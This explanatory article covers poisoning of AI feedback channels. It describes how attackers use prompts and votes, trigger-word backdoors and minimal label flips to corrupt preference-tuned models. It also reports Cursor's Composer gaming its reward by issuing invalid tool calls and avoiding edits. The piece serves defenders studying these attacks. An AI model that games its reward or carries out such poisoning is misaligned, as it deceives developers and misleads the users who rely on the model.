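# Defending user feedback channels against deliberate poisoning by contributors

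## How user ratings become training data, and who tries to corrupt them

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants collect users' reactions, and some train later versions of their models on them. A reaction may be a click on a thumbs-up button, a choice between two answers, a correction, or what the user did next. Any route by which these reactions reach a model's training data is a feedback channel. Almost anyone can open an account and try to poison the channel, which means deliberately supplying false or slanted data so that a model trained on it behaves as the contributor wants. A contributor is anyone, paid or unpaid, who supplies edits, labels, votes or ratings.

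The problem is older than chatbots. Wikipedia lets strangers edit its articles, crowdsourcing platforms pay them to do small tasks, and email services rely on them to help sort spam. All three have faced about two decades of abuse and built defences against it. But they designed those defences for articles, labels and emails, and it takes some care to work out which ones still help when the data is used to train a language model.

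### From a click to a change in the model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of these by training the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web. They then do preference tuning, which uses preference data to change the weights so that responses people preferred become more likely. Preference data records which of two or more responses a person preferred, or whether they liked a single response.

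Many developers put a second model in between. They train this reward model on the preference data until it can score any response, and then use its scores to steer the training of the main model. The usual way to fit a reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B has the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

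$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. If the scores differ by 2, it predicts about an 88% chance that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Some methods drop the separate reward model and apply much the same formula directly to the main model.

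The formula also gives a rough idea of what false data can do. Suppose many people judge the same pair, every honest person picks A, and a share $p$ of the records has the choice reversed but the text left alone, which is called label flipping. The best-fitting score gap is then $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. The gap is about 2.2 with one record in ten reversed and about 0.85 with three in ten, and B overtakes A only when more than half the records are false. An attacker therefore has to outnumber the honest contributors to reverse the result, which would take thousands of accounts on a question that thousands of people rate but perhaps only five on one that hardly anyone rates. Real training is messier, because the same pair rarely comes up twice and the model generalises from one example to similar ones, but the difference between heavily and rarely rated subjects still matters a good deal.

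User feedback can be explicit or implicit. A thumbs-down or a side-by-side choice is explicit because the user knows they are giving an opinion. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as whether a programmer kept the code an assistant wrote or complained in the next message. Implicit signals are far more plentiful because everyone who uses the product produces them, while most people never touch the rating buttons. They are also harder to interpret. For example, a programmer may delete good code because the plan changed.

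### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI assistant that can run on Composer, the company's own coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail, explaining how Cursor trains Composer on its live users. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a numerical reward.

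Cursor's software turns what people do in the editor on their own machines into usable signals. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of its model, Composer, and its servers distil them into rewards. The training system uses those rewards to update all the model's weights, producing a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model. Cursor then runs automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check whether the new checkpoint is unexpectedly worse than the old one. If the tests find no significant regression, the checkpoint goes live and users start generating data on it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

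Speed matters because training works best on data that the current model produced. Older data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data the objective is noisy and it takes large batches to see progress. They tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the new version and others the old. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

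The Cursor team worried less about manipulation by users than about reward hacking, in which training settles on behaviour that earns a good score without doing what the developer wanted. Cursor at first discarded records in which Composer issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Because a discarded record could never carry a penalty, training pushed Composer towards invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Both problems came from a rule about which behaviour to count, and a person who guessed such a rule could exploit it too.

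Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are somewhat reassured that "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" than a benchmark. If a hack makes the product worse, people complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. This is a fair argument about those users, but it fails for a contributor who fakes satisfaction, because the complaint that would have exposed the fault is never made. The Cursor team does not discuss contributors who do this.

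It is unclear whether the loop still runs in this form. Cursor's later announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, does not mention live users. The "textual feedback" it describes comes from Cursor itself, which inserts a short hint, such as a list of the tools that exist, at the point where the model went wrong, and then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and at the end of November Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the product is now called Grok Build. Among the large laboratories, OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as a reward, in its account of the GPT-4o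 update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users.

### What an attacker controls

Someone who wants to poison a chatbot through its rating buttons chooses both the rating and the prompt, which determines the subject of the training record. Up to a point, they can also pose as many people by running many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. Accounts are easy to get. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey that draws on Google's work against spam and fraud, describes busy black-market forums that sell accounts and internet addresses. Companies can cap how much data each user contributes, so that an attacker has to buy more accounts.

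The attacker usually cannot write the responses, only vote on the model's answers, and so cannot upvote a sentence the model never produces. But a carefully worded prompt can draw out an answer close to the one the attacker wants, and experimenters have changed models' behaviour with prompts and votes alone. Some channels also let contributors write the preferred answer in a corrections box, or rewrite the assistant's output in a code editor.

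Implicit signals take more effort to fake than a click on a rating button. A Cursor user would have to accept an edit and leave it in a project for a while to fake approval, or write an annoyed message to fake disapproval. However, a script could do either, and the company has no button whose clicks it could monitor for a sudden surge.

Attackers also rarely know which records the company keeps, how much weight each one carries or when the next training run will start. To keep it that way, Bursztein recommends giving people who probe a system as little information as possible, and giving it late. Updating a model several times a day removes part of this protection, because an attacker can vote in the morning and look for an effect in the evening. The effect may be too small to see when every batch contains billions of tokens, but the attacker can easily try again the next day.

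### Four kinds of bad feedback

Only some bad feedback is poisoning, and a defence that works against one kind can be useless against another.

Careless feedback comes from people who click without reading. They may be in a hurry or want to finish a task that pays a fixed sum. Their errors don't consistently favor any particular response, so they shrink the gap between good and bad responses in the formula above without reversing it. A developer can often compensate by collecting more data.

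Sincere but unhelpful feedback is harder to average away. A person may honestly prefer the longer answer, the flattering one, or the one that confirms a mistaken belief, and thousands of other people may share the preference, so collecting more ratings reinforces the bias. Tests for bad faith will not catch these contributors, because they are sincere. Whether a developer should call their ratings wrong depends partly on what the model is for.

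Trolls give false or offensive feedback for fun or out of spite, and mostly do not care which part of the system they damage. Their feedback tends to be easy to spot. For example, a troll who downvotes every correct answer soon has a rating history unlike other users'.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour on one subject, or in response to one trigger, and leaves its other behaviour normal. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) contrasts it with nontargeted attacks, which degrade performance overall. A contributor with a narrow target has good reason to be honest about everything else. They can rate answers about cooking and Python conscientiously for months and lie only about one company or political event. Their overall accuracy may then be better than the average user's, and a developer who looks only at that figure will trust them more than most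 users.

A developer cannot distinguish these people by a single rating, because any of them could give a good answer a thumbs-down. The developer needs more evidence, such as the contributor's other ratings, other contributors' ratings of the same answer, or an independent check on what the right answer was.

### Attacks on feedback so far

The best-documented attacks on a feedback channel come from email. Gmail's spam filter learns in part from users, who can report a message as spam or mark one in the spam folder as "not spam". Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge quantities of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers wanted to shift the filter's learned boundary between good and bad mail so that it would let later spam through. Bursztein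 does not say how far any of the four attempts moved the boundary. Google's defences included tests that a new filter had to pass before release.

The spammers had an advantage because they controlled both the text of the emails and its label, while a person rating a chatbot has to work with text that the model wrote. The cases are otherwise similar, in that the attacker needs many accounts and sends signals that look just like an ordinary user's.

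Attackers also use feedback to hurt other people. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to try to lower its ranking in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein also reproduces a black-market post on how to use Google against a competitor, and concludes, "Any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content." Anti-abuse teams like Bursztein's see little besides abuse, but this is still a reasonable assumption to design by.

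The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn from its conversations with Twitter users. Microsoft released it in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Tay is a weaker example of poisoning than its fame suggests, because some of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, which required no corrupted training data. But it did show how quickly people will try to corrupt a system that is advertised as learning from them.

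In 2026 such crowds organised around training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini to make* describes a growing online movement that wants to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. One of its projects, Poison Fountain, started in January. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, so that the crawlers that collect text for AI companies pick up an almost endless supply of computer code containing bugs and logical errors. The organisers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes their website as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told *The Register* that the members work for major American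 AI companies.

The Reddit group r/poisonai, which also dates from January, is more of a running joke. Members post absurd false news in the style of real headlines to show how readily models repeat untruths as fact. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported 45,000 subscribers, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000 by August. Reddit has taken no action, and its spokesperson told AdNews that the group "is clearly satire".

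In June, DuckDuckGo's AI answers told people that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the joke partly to r/poisonai. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the result. The episode probably involved no training, although the press treated it as a success for data poisoning. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The incident dates from 25 June, less than three weeks after 7 June, the date of death given in the false story. The model more likely read web pages during the search than absorbed the story in training so soon after it appeared.

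Other people have different reasons for poisoning web data. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) presents it as civil disobedience, in the tradition of hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. Governments and their allies have political reasons. For DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers audited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on, and found material from the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Others want to sell things. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a Reddit group on biohacking complain that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy covertly spam the group so that chatbots will pick up their posts. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash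 University, told AdNews that such marketing and data poisoning are functionally similar, and that which term people use depends on their point of view.

Nearly all of this activity targets text on the web rather than rating buttons. Web text is easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker writes every word and needs no account with an AI company. The attacker may not need to write much, either. Anand cites a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. But the same motives would apply to ratings. Someone willing to invent a news story to mislead a chatbot would presumably also take the easier step of clicking thumbs-up under a false answer.

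None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of a large chatbot's rating channel, and the reporting on r/poisonai by Dellinger, Tom's Guide and AdNews doesn't mention one. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because only the company that runs a chatbot can see its rating logs, and it has little to gain from disclosing an attack. The company also may not notice an attack, since a reversed vote looks the same as an honest disagreement. A firm that had taught a chatbot to recommend its products would want to keep that secret, unlike the pranksters who wanted publicity for getting a search engine to announce a president's death.

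## What poisoned ratings have done to models in experiments

Researchers have poisoned their own models to learn how much damage false ratings can do. Of these experiments, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the position of an ordinary chatbot user, because the attacker can only type prompts and vote on the responses.

### An attacker with only prompts and votes

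The team, based at MIT, worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a freely downloadable model with 7 billion weights. Their training sets combined UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset used to represent honest users, with simulated feedback from an attacker who upvotes false answers on a chosen subject and downvotes true ones. They then trained the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that learns from single likes and dislikes and needs no separate reward model.

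The attack works even if the model gives the false answer only some of the time. Suppose a prompt leads the model to give the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise, and the attacker upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. Each upvote pushes up the model's internal score for that answer in proportion to $1-p$, the room its probability still has to grow. The attacker gets to cast that vote only a fraction $p$ of the time, so the average push per prompt is

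$$p \times (1-p)$$

The push is zero if the model never gives the false answer, because the attacker has nothing to upvote. It is also zero if the model always gives the false answer, because upvotes can't make that answer any more likely. The push is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives the false answer half the time. If the model gives it once in a hundred tries, the attacker needs about 25 times as many prompts for the same effect. Real training is more complicated, since a response is a string of tokens and the method also keeps the model near its starting point, but the same logic applies.

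Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts that made the two answers about equally likely. When they tested these prompts, GPT-5, which they did not train, gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr 68%.

So far this only changes how the model responds to the attacker's peculiar prompts. The damage comes from generalisation, because the same weights produce the answers to everyone else's questions. Training on one prompt therefore also changes the answers to similar prompts. To measure this, the team asked the trained model plain questions without the attacker's wording.

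In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented African animal as real. With 200 poisoned records in a training set of 2,000, the model chose the false claim over the true one in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before the attack. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question an ordinary user would ask.

Poisoning was more effective with false financial news. The unpoisoned model picked the false headline 34% of the time, and 200 poisoned records in 2,000 raised this to about 81%. With only 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time.

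These questions offered two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The attack on the invented animal moved the model from firmly rejecting the claim to nearly chance level, while the model came to clearly prefer the false news.

In the third test, the attacker rewarded code that fetches data from a website without checking the site's security certificate, which leaves users open to interception. After training on the usual mix of 200 poisoned records in 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues give no rate for the unpoisoned model alongside this figure. Plenty of real code on the web skips the same check, so the model may have written some insecure code even before the poisoning.

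Despite these changes, scores on TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of a standard exam of general ability for language models, stayed about the same.

### Where the attack fell short

The false facts mostly failed to appear in answers to open-ended questions, which are what most people ask a chatbot. The team tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 records, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. The model always went back to its old answers when asked an open-ended question about the animal or the financial news, even after training on 2,000 poisoned records. False content appeared, in 16% of answers, only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 records, and no ordinary user will ever supply half of a large chatbot's feedback.

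In another test, the researchers gave themselves direct access to the training data and paired plain questions with false answers marked as liked. The same 200 records in 2,000 then produced the false claim in 93% of open-ended responses. Preference tuning can therefore plant a false fact effectively. The contrast between the tests suggests that an attacker with only votes struggles to get a false claim learned from contrived prompts to appear in answers to natural ones. This is a concern for products with a corrections box, which gives contributors something much closer to direct access.

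Insecure code probably did better in open-ended tests because the model already knew the pattern. The votes only had to make the model use it more often, whereas with the animal they had to overcome what the model had learned before. An attacker would presumably find it easier to promote one real brand over another than to convince a model that an imaginary brand exists.

Some of the gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended results may come from differences in training. For the open-ended tests, the team used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-fifth as large and made three passes through the data instead of one, because the model tended to break down otherwise.

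The team repeated the invented-animal attack with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method that learns from pairs of responses and, like KTO, uses no reward model. The effect was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept because KTO gave 51% to 65% on the same multiple-choice test. The result does show that the attack is not entirely specific to KTO, but a developer who uses DPO has less to fear from this particular attack than one who uses KTO.

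There are other reasons to hesitate before applying the results to a commercial chatbot. The models were much smaller than today's best. The attacker's logs were simulated and went into training unfiltered, whereas companies may well have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. The honest feedback came from a general-purpose dataset, so it contained little or nothing to contradict the attacker about an imaginary animal or a stock-market crash. Real users who asked about the stock market would notice a false crash, and some would click thumbs-down.

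### Attackers with more control

Earlier experiments gave the attacker more power, usually that of a paid annotator. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The annotator wants a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests unless they contain the word. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful response from 75% to 44% when the word was present. About 5% had to be poisoned before the chatbot trained with the reward model reliably complied with harmful requests containing the word, so much of the attack's effect was evidently lost in this second stage of training.

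In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think*, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) studied DPO, which omits that second stage. An attacker who chose the most influential records needed to poison only 0.5% of the data to plant such a backdoor. The researchers put the figure for the reward-model route at 4% or more.

Fu and colleagues (2024) built a standard test of these attacks, *PoisonBench*, and ran it on 21 models. Some of the attacks try to insert a brand or a politician's name into responses, and others try to make the model less helpful or less honest when a trigger is present. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, highlight two of its findings. The size of the effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, and models often responded to variations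 on the trigger that were not in their training data. Fu and colleagues also found that larger models were not necessarily more resistant, which makes it less likely that the results on 7-billion-weight models will fade with scale.

In all of these experiments, the attacker chose the text as well as the label, or at least chose which records to corrupt after seeing the dataset. A chatbot user can do neither, so the studies are better guides to what a dishonest contractor, or someone who breaks into a company's stored ratings, could do.

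### How few labels an attacker needs to flip

Two recent papers examine how efficiently someone could use label flipping, which looks like the weakest form of attack. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started with RankPoison, an older attack in which a malicious annotator reverses preferences so that the model learns to write longer answers. They asked whether fewer reversals could do the same damage.

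An attacker can often flip fewer labels and still produce the same change in a reward model. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from them. The models that Kusaka and colleagues used had between 3,072 and 5,120 features. If the dataset contains many more pairs of responses than features, different sets of flipped labels can change the reward model in the same way, and the attacker can use standard optimisation software to search for the smallest set. In simulations, this search began to reduce the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

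Tests of the method used real preference data and started from an attack that flipped 5% of the labels. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, the method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and there was none on a dataset of only 3,820. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker too. On the largest dataset, the original attack made the answers of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, 55% longer, and the version with fewer flips made them 27% longer.

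Even with the largest reduction, the attacker still has to flip about 5,600 labels and see the whole dataset to choose them, so the attack is a poor option for an outsider. One theoretical result is useful to developers. If the features stay fixed while the reward model learns, a richer set of features never reduces the number of labels the attacker must flip, and may increase it.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, did a similar analysis for DPO. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means preference tuning with a reward model, but many people use it for DPO too.) They studied a simplified model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. There, flipping a given label pushes training by the same amount in the same direction, whatever state the model is in. An attacker who wants to move the model to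 a particular target therefore has to find a set of flips whose pushes add up to the right total.

This gives a simple minimum. If the required total push has length $G$, and a single flip can contribute at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting of DPO, then the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{G}{2\beta}$$

flips. Usually the number is higher, because the available pushes point in different directions and partly cancel. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach the target at all, and these are easier to meet when the pairs in the dataset are varied. A developer could in principle use such a condition as a guarantee, but only for a specified target and only for the simplified model.

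Their experiments are small. The attack flipped 7 of 50 labels in one and 10 of 401 in another, all from a public dataset of preferences between Reddit answers. The researchers picked a set of flips, defined the target as whatever those flips would produce, and checked whether their algorithms could find the flips again, which they often could. This tests the search method but doesn't show whether a handful of flips could reach a target that a real attacker would care about.

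### Extracting other people's contributions

A contributor may want to steal data rather than change what the model says. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) considers a company that collects questions and answers from the public and trains a model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The attacker submits innocent-looking maths and coding examples that make the finished model more likely to repeat questions from its training data. The attacker then queries the model and collects its output.

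Even without an attack, 2.38% of the training questions in one test on Qwen2.5-14B could be recovered almost word for word from the trained model. Adding 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 honest ones raised that to 8.84%. The attacker could write both the prompt and the response in each poisoned example. An attacker who could only send prompts to a chatbot, and had to rely on its responses, did much worse. With 100 poisoned examples on the same task, the rate was 3.49% for that attacker and 8.44% for the one who wrote both parts.

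The experiment did not involve ratings. Preference tuning normally trains the model on responses, not users' prompts, and Furukawa and Oprea found that leaks shrank when they trained only on responses, so the danger from a thumbs-up button is probably smaller. The danger is greater for companies that save whole conversations and train on them, because someone might have pasted in a contract or a medical question.

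### Does the number of poisoned records matter, or their share?

A large chatbot might collect millions of ratings. An attacker who needs to supply 1% of them would have to produce tens of thousands, and more as the product grows, but growth offers no protection if 200 are enough regardless of the total.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that Anand cites. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times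 as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

The researchers also fine-tuned finished chatbots. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when the prompt contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. Hillel and colleagues report the same pattern for votes, and Furukawa and Oprea found that leakage from a fixed number of poisoned examples stayed similar as the amount of clean data grew.

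Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reach a less alarming conclusion by proof. Their attacker adds invented preference pairs to a clean dataset until the trained model behaves almost exactly like a target model. For DPO, they prove that the number of added pairs, $n$, must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\lambda}{\xi}(d-\delta)^2 - N$$

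Here $d$ is the distance between the starting model's weights and the target's, $\delta$ is the largest distance from the target that the attacker will accept (less than $d$), $\lambda$ is how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point, $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28, and $N$ is the number of clean pairs. When $\delta$ is close to zero, doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the first term, so a distant target can require a very large poisoned set.

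The lower bound above weakens as clean data is added. The clean pairs enter the formula with a minus sign, because in the attacker's best case the honest data already pulls towards the target. Once $N$ is large enough, the right-hand side is negative and the bound rules nothing out. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that the poisoned set must grow in proportion to the clean one. The terms that do grow with the clean data are in Nika and colleagues' upper bounds, which give a number of poisoned pairs that is always sufficient. They don't show that an attacker needs that many.

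So the two results conflict less than they seem to, and most of the remaining difference comes from what the attacker wants. Nika and colleagues' attacker has to dictate the model's behaviour on every prompt that matters, while Souly and colleagues' attacker wants only one odd reaction to one phrase and can leave the model's other behaviour normal. Anthropic limits Souly and colleagues' finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

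The effect of poisoned data also depends on whether honest data counteracts it. A secret trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text does not teach the model that the phrase is harmless. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result: the poisoned votes all pull in one direction, while ordinary feedback about other subjects pulls in unrelated directions and cancels little of their effect. If thousands of honest users rate answers on the attacker's subject, their votes directly oppose the false ones, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. On this view, the poisoned share of records on the same subject matters, rather than the share of all records.

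Batch size may also matter. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on batches of 32 examples, and Hillel and colleagues on batches of 33. With batches that small, extra clean data mostly adds training steps, and each poisoned record keeps its full weight in the step where it appears. Cursor's system averages over far larger batches, which should dilute each false vote, though none of these studies tested ratings at that scale.

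Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then kept training the model on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, in ways they could not explain. Learning from honest users might weaken the effect of poisoned ratings on a chatbot in the same way, but an attacker can also keep voting.

The number of poisoned examples also doesn't reliably predict how much harm they do. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on examples that paired African American Vernacular English with racist replies. With 50 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.6 on a measure of toxic output in response to that dialect. It scored 1.5 with 100 poisoned examples and 2.4 with 200, both lower than its score of 5.3 with none. A smaller model trained on the same 200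 examples scored 66. Because results vary this much, it is unwise to treat 100 or 250 examples as a safe limit below which a developer can ignore false data.

### What a defence has to catch

On this evidence, a developer should plan for an attacker who submits a few hundred ratings on one subject, all biased in the same direction, which one determined person could do in a few weeks. These ratings might make up 1% of the training set or much less.

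General tests will not reveal the damage, so a developer has to ask the model about the subject the attacker chose. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists unchanged performance on clean data among the standard measures of a poisoning attack, since a model that got worse overall would arouse suspicion. Hillel and colleagues' attacks preserved that performance without special effort.

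Checking the text of each contribution may not help much either. Furukawa and Oprea tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on their poisoned examples, in ten set-ups. Five set-ups caught none of the poison. The best caught 39% of it, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. In a rating channel, the responses come from the developer's own model, so they will probably look even more normal.

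The prompts are a better place to look, at least for the MIT attack, which depends on the attacker steering the model towards a particular sentence and then voting for it. A developer could discard ratings on any response whose wording the user had dictated. Hillel and colleagues found that varying the wording of the prompts did not weaken the attack, and slightly improved it in open-ended tests, so a filter for one fixed phrase would soon be useless.

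That leaves the pattern of many votes on a narrow subject, all in agreement, but honest people also vote this way. A nurse might rate only medical answers and mark down the same dangerous mistake every time it appears. A developer who discarded those ratings would lose some of the most valuable feedback the product gets.

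## Classifiers trained on reverted edits

Wikipedia's volunteers also have to separate malicious contributions from odd but sincere ones, and too many arrive for anyone to read them all. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at about 16 edits a second. The volunteers therefore use classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new items into categories. The examples come largely from Wikipedia's own history. An editor who sees a bad change can revert it by restoring an earlier version of the page, and every revert leaves a public record that somebody objected.

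### From an edit to a score

Engineers first turn each edit into a list of features. Some describe the text, such as how many words the editor added and whether any are obscene. Others describe the page, since some pages attract more vandalism than others. Some describe timing, such as how long ago the previous edit was. The rest describe whether the editor has registered, how old the account is, and whether the community has given it special rights.

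The classifier also needs labels to learn from. Volunteers can read a sample of edits and mark the bad ones, which is slow but lets them record what they think the editor intended. The alternative is to label an edit as bad if somebody later reverted it. This takes no extra labeling work and yields millions of examples, but more of the labels are wrong.

The trained classifier scores each new edit from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning higher risk. Bots (automated accounts) revert edits that score above a threshold, while volunteers called patrollers use the scores to decide what to read first. The two uses need different thresholds. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, suggest that a bot needs a precision of 90% to 99%, where precision is the share of flagged edits that are bad. Patrollers can accept much lower precision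 in return for high recall, the share of bad edits that the classifier flags.

Some researchers classify accounts instead of edits. In *VEWS*, Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian (2015) studied about 33,000 Wikipedia editors, around half of them vandals, and tried to tell the two groups apart by their editing patterns alone. Vandals tended to make their next edit sooner than other editors did and were less likely to visit articles' discussion pages. The system classified more than 85% of the accounts correctly without using data on reverts. When both the system and the bot ClueBot NG detected a vandal, the system did so 2.39 edits earlier on average.

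### From hand-written rules to language models

The first anti-vandalism bots followed handwritten rules, such as reverting an edit that blanked a page or added a swear word. Vandals could evade a list of banned words by misspelling them, and a bot could revert an innocent editor who quoted a swear word.

ClueBot NG, which began running on English Wikipedia in 2010, replaced the rules with a neural network trained on edits that people had labelled. It reverts bad edits automatically, often within seconds. In the first half of 2011 it broke down four times, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as a natural experiment. People still reverted vandalism while the bot was down, but more slowly, and according to Sarabadani and colleagues' summary of the results, vandalised articles got twice as many views.

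The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, introduced a scoring service called ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service) in the mid-2010s. ORES supplies scores that anyone can use to build tools, but does not revert edits itself. On many Wikipedias, it gives each edit one score for whether the edit is damaging and another for whether the editor acted in good faith. If a newcomer breaks a table while trying to fix it, the edit should score high on both. A patroller can then undo the damage and write a friendly note instead of a warning.

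The Foundation's newer revert-risk models predict only whether someone will revert an edit. For the 2023 version, Trokhymovych and colleagues trained a single system on 8.6 million edits in 47 languages. They adapted a language model to score the page's title and the sentences an editor had added, changed or removed. A second classifier combined those scores with facts about the edit and the editor. They tested the system on the following week's edits. With the threshold set to catch 75% of the edits that people reverted, its precision was 28%, against 22% for ORES. The gap was larger on edits by unregistered users, at 43% against 31%.

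Researchers often compare such systems by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random bad edit a higher score than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. ORES reached 0.84 and the new model 0.88. But a crude rule that treats every unregistered user as a vandal got 0.75, so much of these systems' performance may come from information about who made the edit.

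The newest research system covers Wikidata, a database of facts that Wikipedia, search engines and voice assistants draw on. In 2017 a vandal changed its entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got "Despacito". Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, turn every change to the database into a short text so that a single language model can score it. Their system reached an AUC of 0.924, against 0.859 for ORES. To catch 99% of the bad edits, patrollers would have to read 29% of all edits instead of 55%. The researchers wanted tests with editors and a community discussion before deployment.

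### Choosing a threshold

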